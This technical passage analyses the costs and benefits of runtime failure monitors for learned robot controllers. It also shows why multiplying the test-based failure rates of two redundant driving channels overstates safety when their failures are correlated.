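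Of 1,000 attempts watched by the first monitor, 137 would fail if left to run. The monitor catches about 121 of these, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total saving of about 11 resets. It also interrupts about 63 attempts that would have succeeded. Each of these interruptions adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again and may fail the next time, for a total loss of about 78 resets. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms in only 1% of successful attempts. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise them in no more than about 3%.

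None of the monitors clearly reduced costs for either model on its main set of tasks, although they had scored better on standard measures of prediction and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. The prediction scores were misleading partly because every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a program that only counted steps could identify the failures perfectly. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost instead, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on new attempts.

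Alarms can be worthwhile when failures are common. With a weakened network, the monitor that reads internal signals reduced costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed. A network good enough for a failure budget would fail far less often. If it failed in one attempt in 10,000 and the costs stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.001% for the monitor to break even.

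These figures leave out harm. A failed attempt here only wasted time, but a missed demand in a car may kill someone. If each alarm in the first example had also prevented damage equivalent to slightly more than half a reset, the monitor would have been worth using. The result is a strong warning about false alarms and about judging monitors by prediction alone, but it does not show that safety monitors are useless.

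It also illustrates why similar tests should not count as independent. The modified tasks were all variations of ten basic tasks. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% range for the number of extra resets with the first monitor widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

### Multiplying the test results of two road channels

A car maker that runs conventional safety software beside a learned driver can seem to avoid the 3/n limit. Suppose each channel drives 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which supports a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the rate the worked budget allows, from only 60,000 hours of testing in total.

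Multiplying two hourly rates gives a rate per hour squared, so the calculation also needs to include how long each failure lasts. If failures are independent and last one second each, both channels will be faulty at the same moment about 6 × 10⁻¹² times per hour, which would make the claim of 10⁻⁸ far too cautious.

But if just 1% of the learned driver's failures also defeat the safety software, both fail together 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a hundred times the claimed rate. The tests would almost certainly not reveal this, because if the two channels drove the same 30,000 hours together, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.03.

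A more informative trial would record every dangerous failure of the learned driver and replay it to the safety software. If the software handled 300 such failures without a miss, the trial would show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such failures. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, collecting 300 would take three million hours, and the result would support a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting 10⁻⁸ would take 30,000 recorded failures and 300 million hours, as long as testing the pair as a single system. Simulated failures would be quicker to collect, but they would support these rates only if they resembled the real ones.

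Published tests of such pairs are much smaller than this. Synergistic Simplex, for example, avoided a collision in all ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane, so its failure probability could still be as high as 26%. Developers who multiply two channels' failure rates should therefore also publish how many of the first channel's failures the second encountered and how many it missed.
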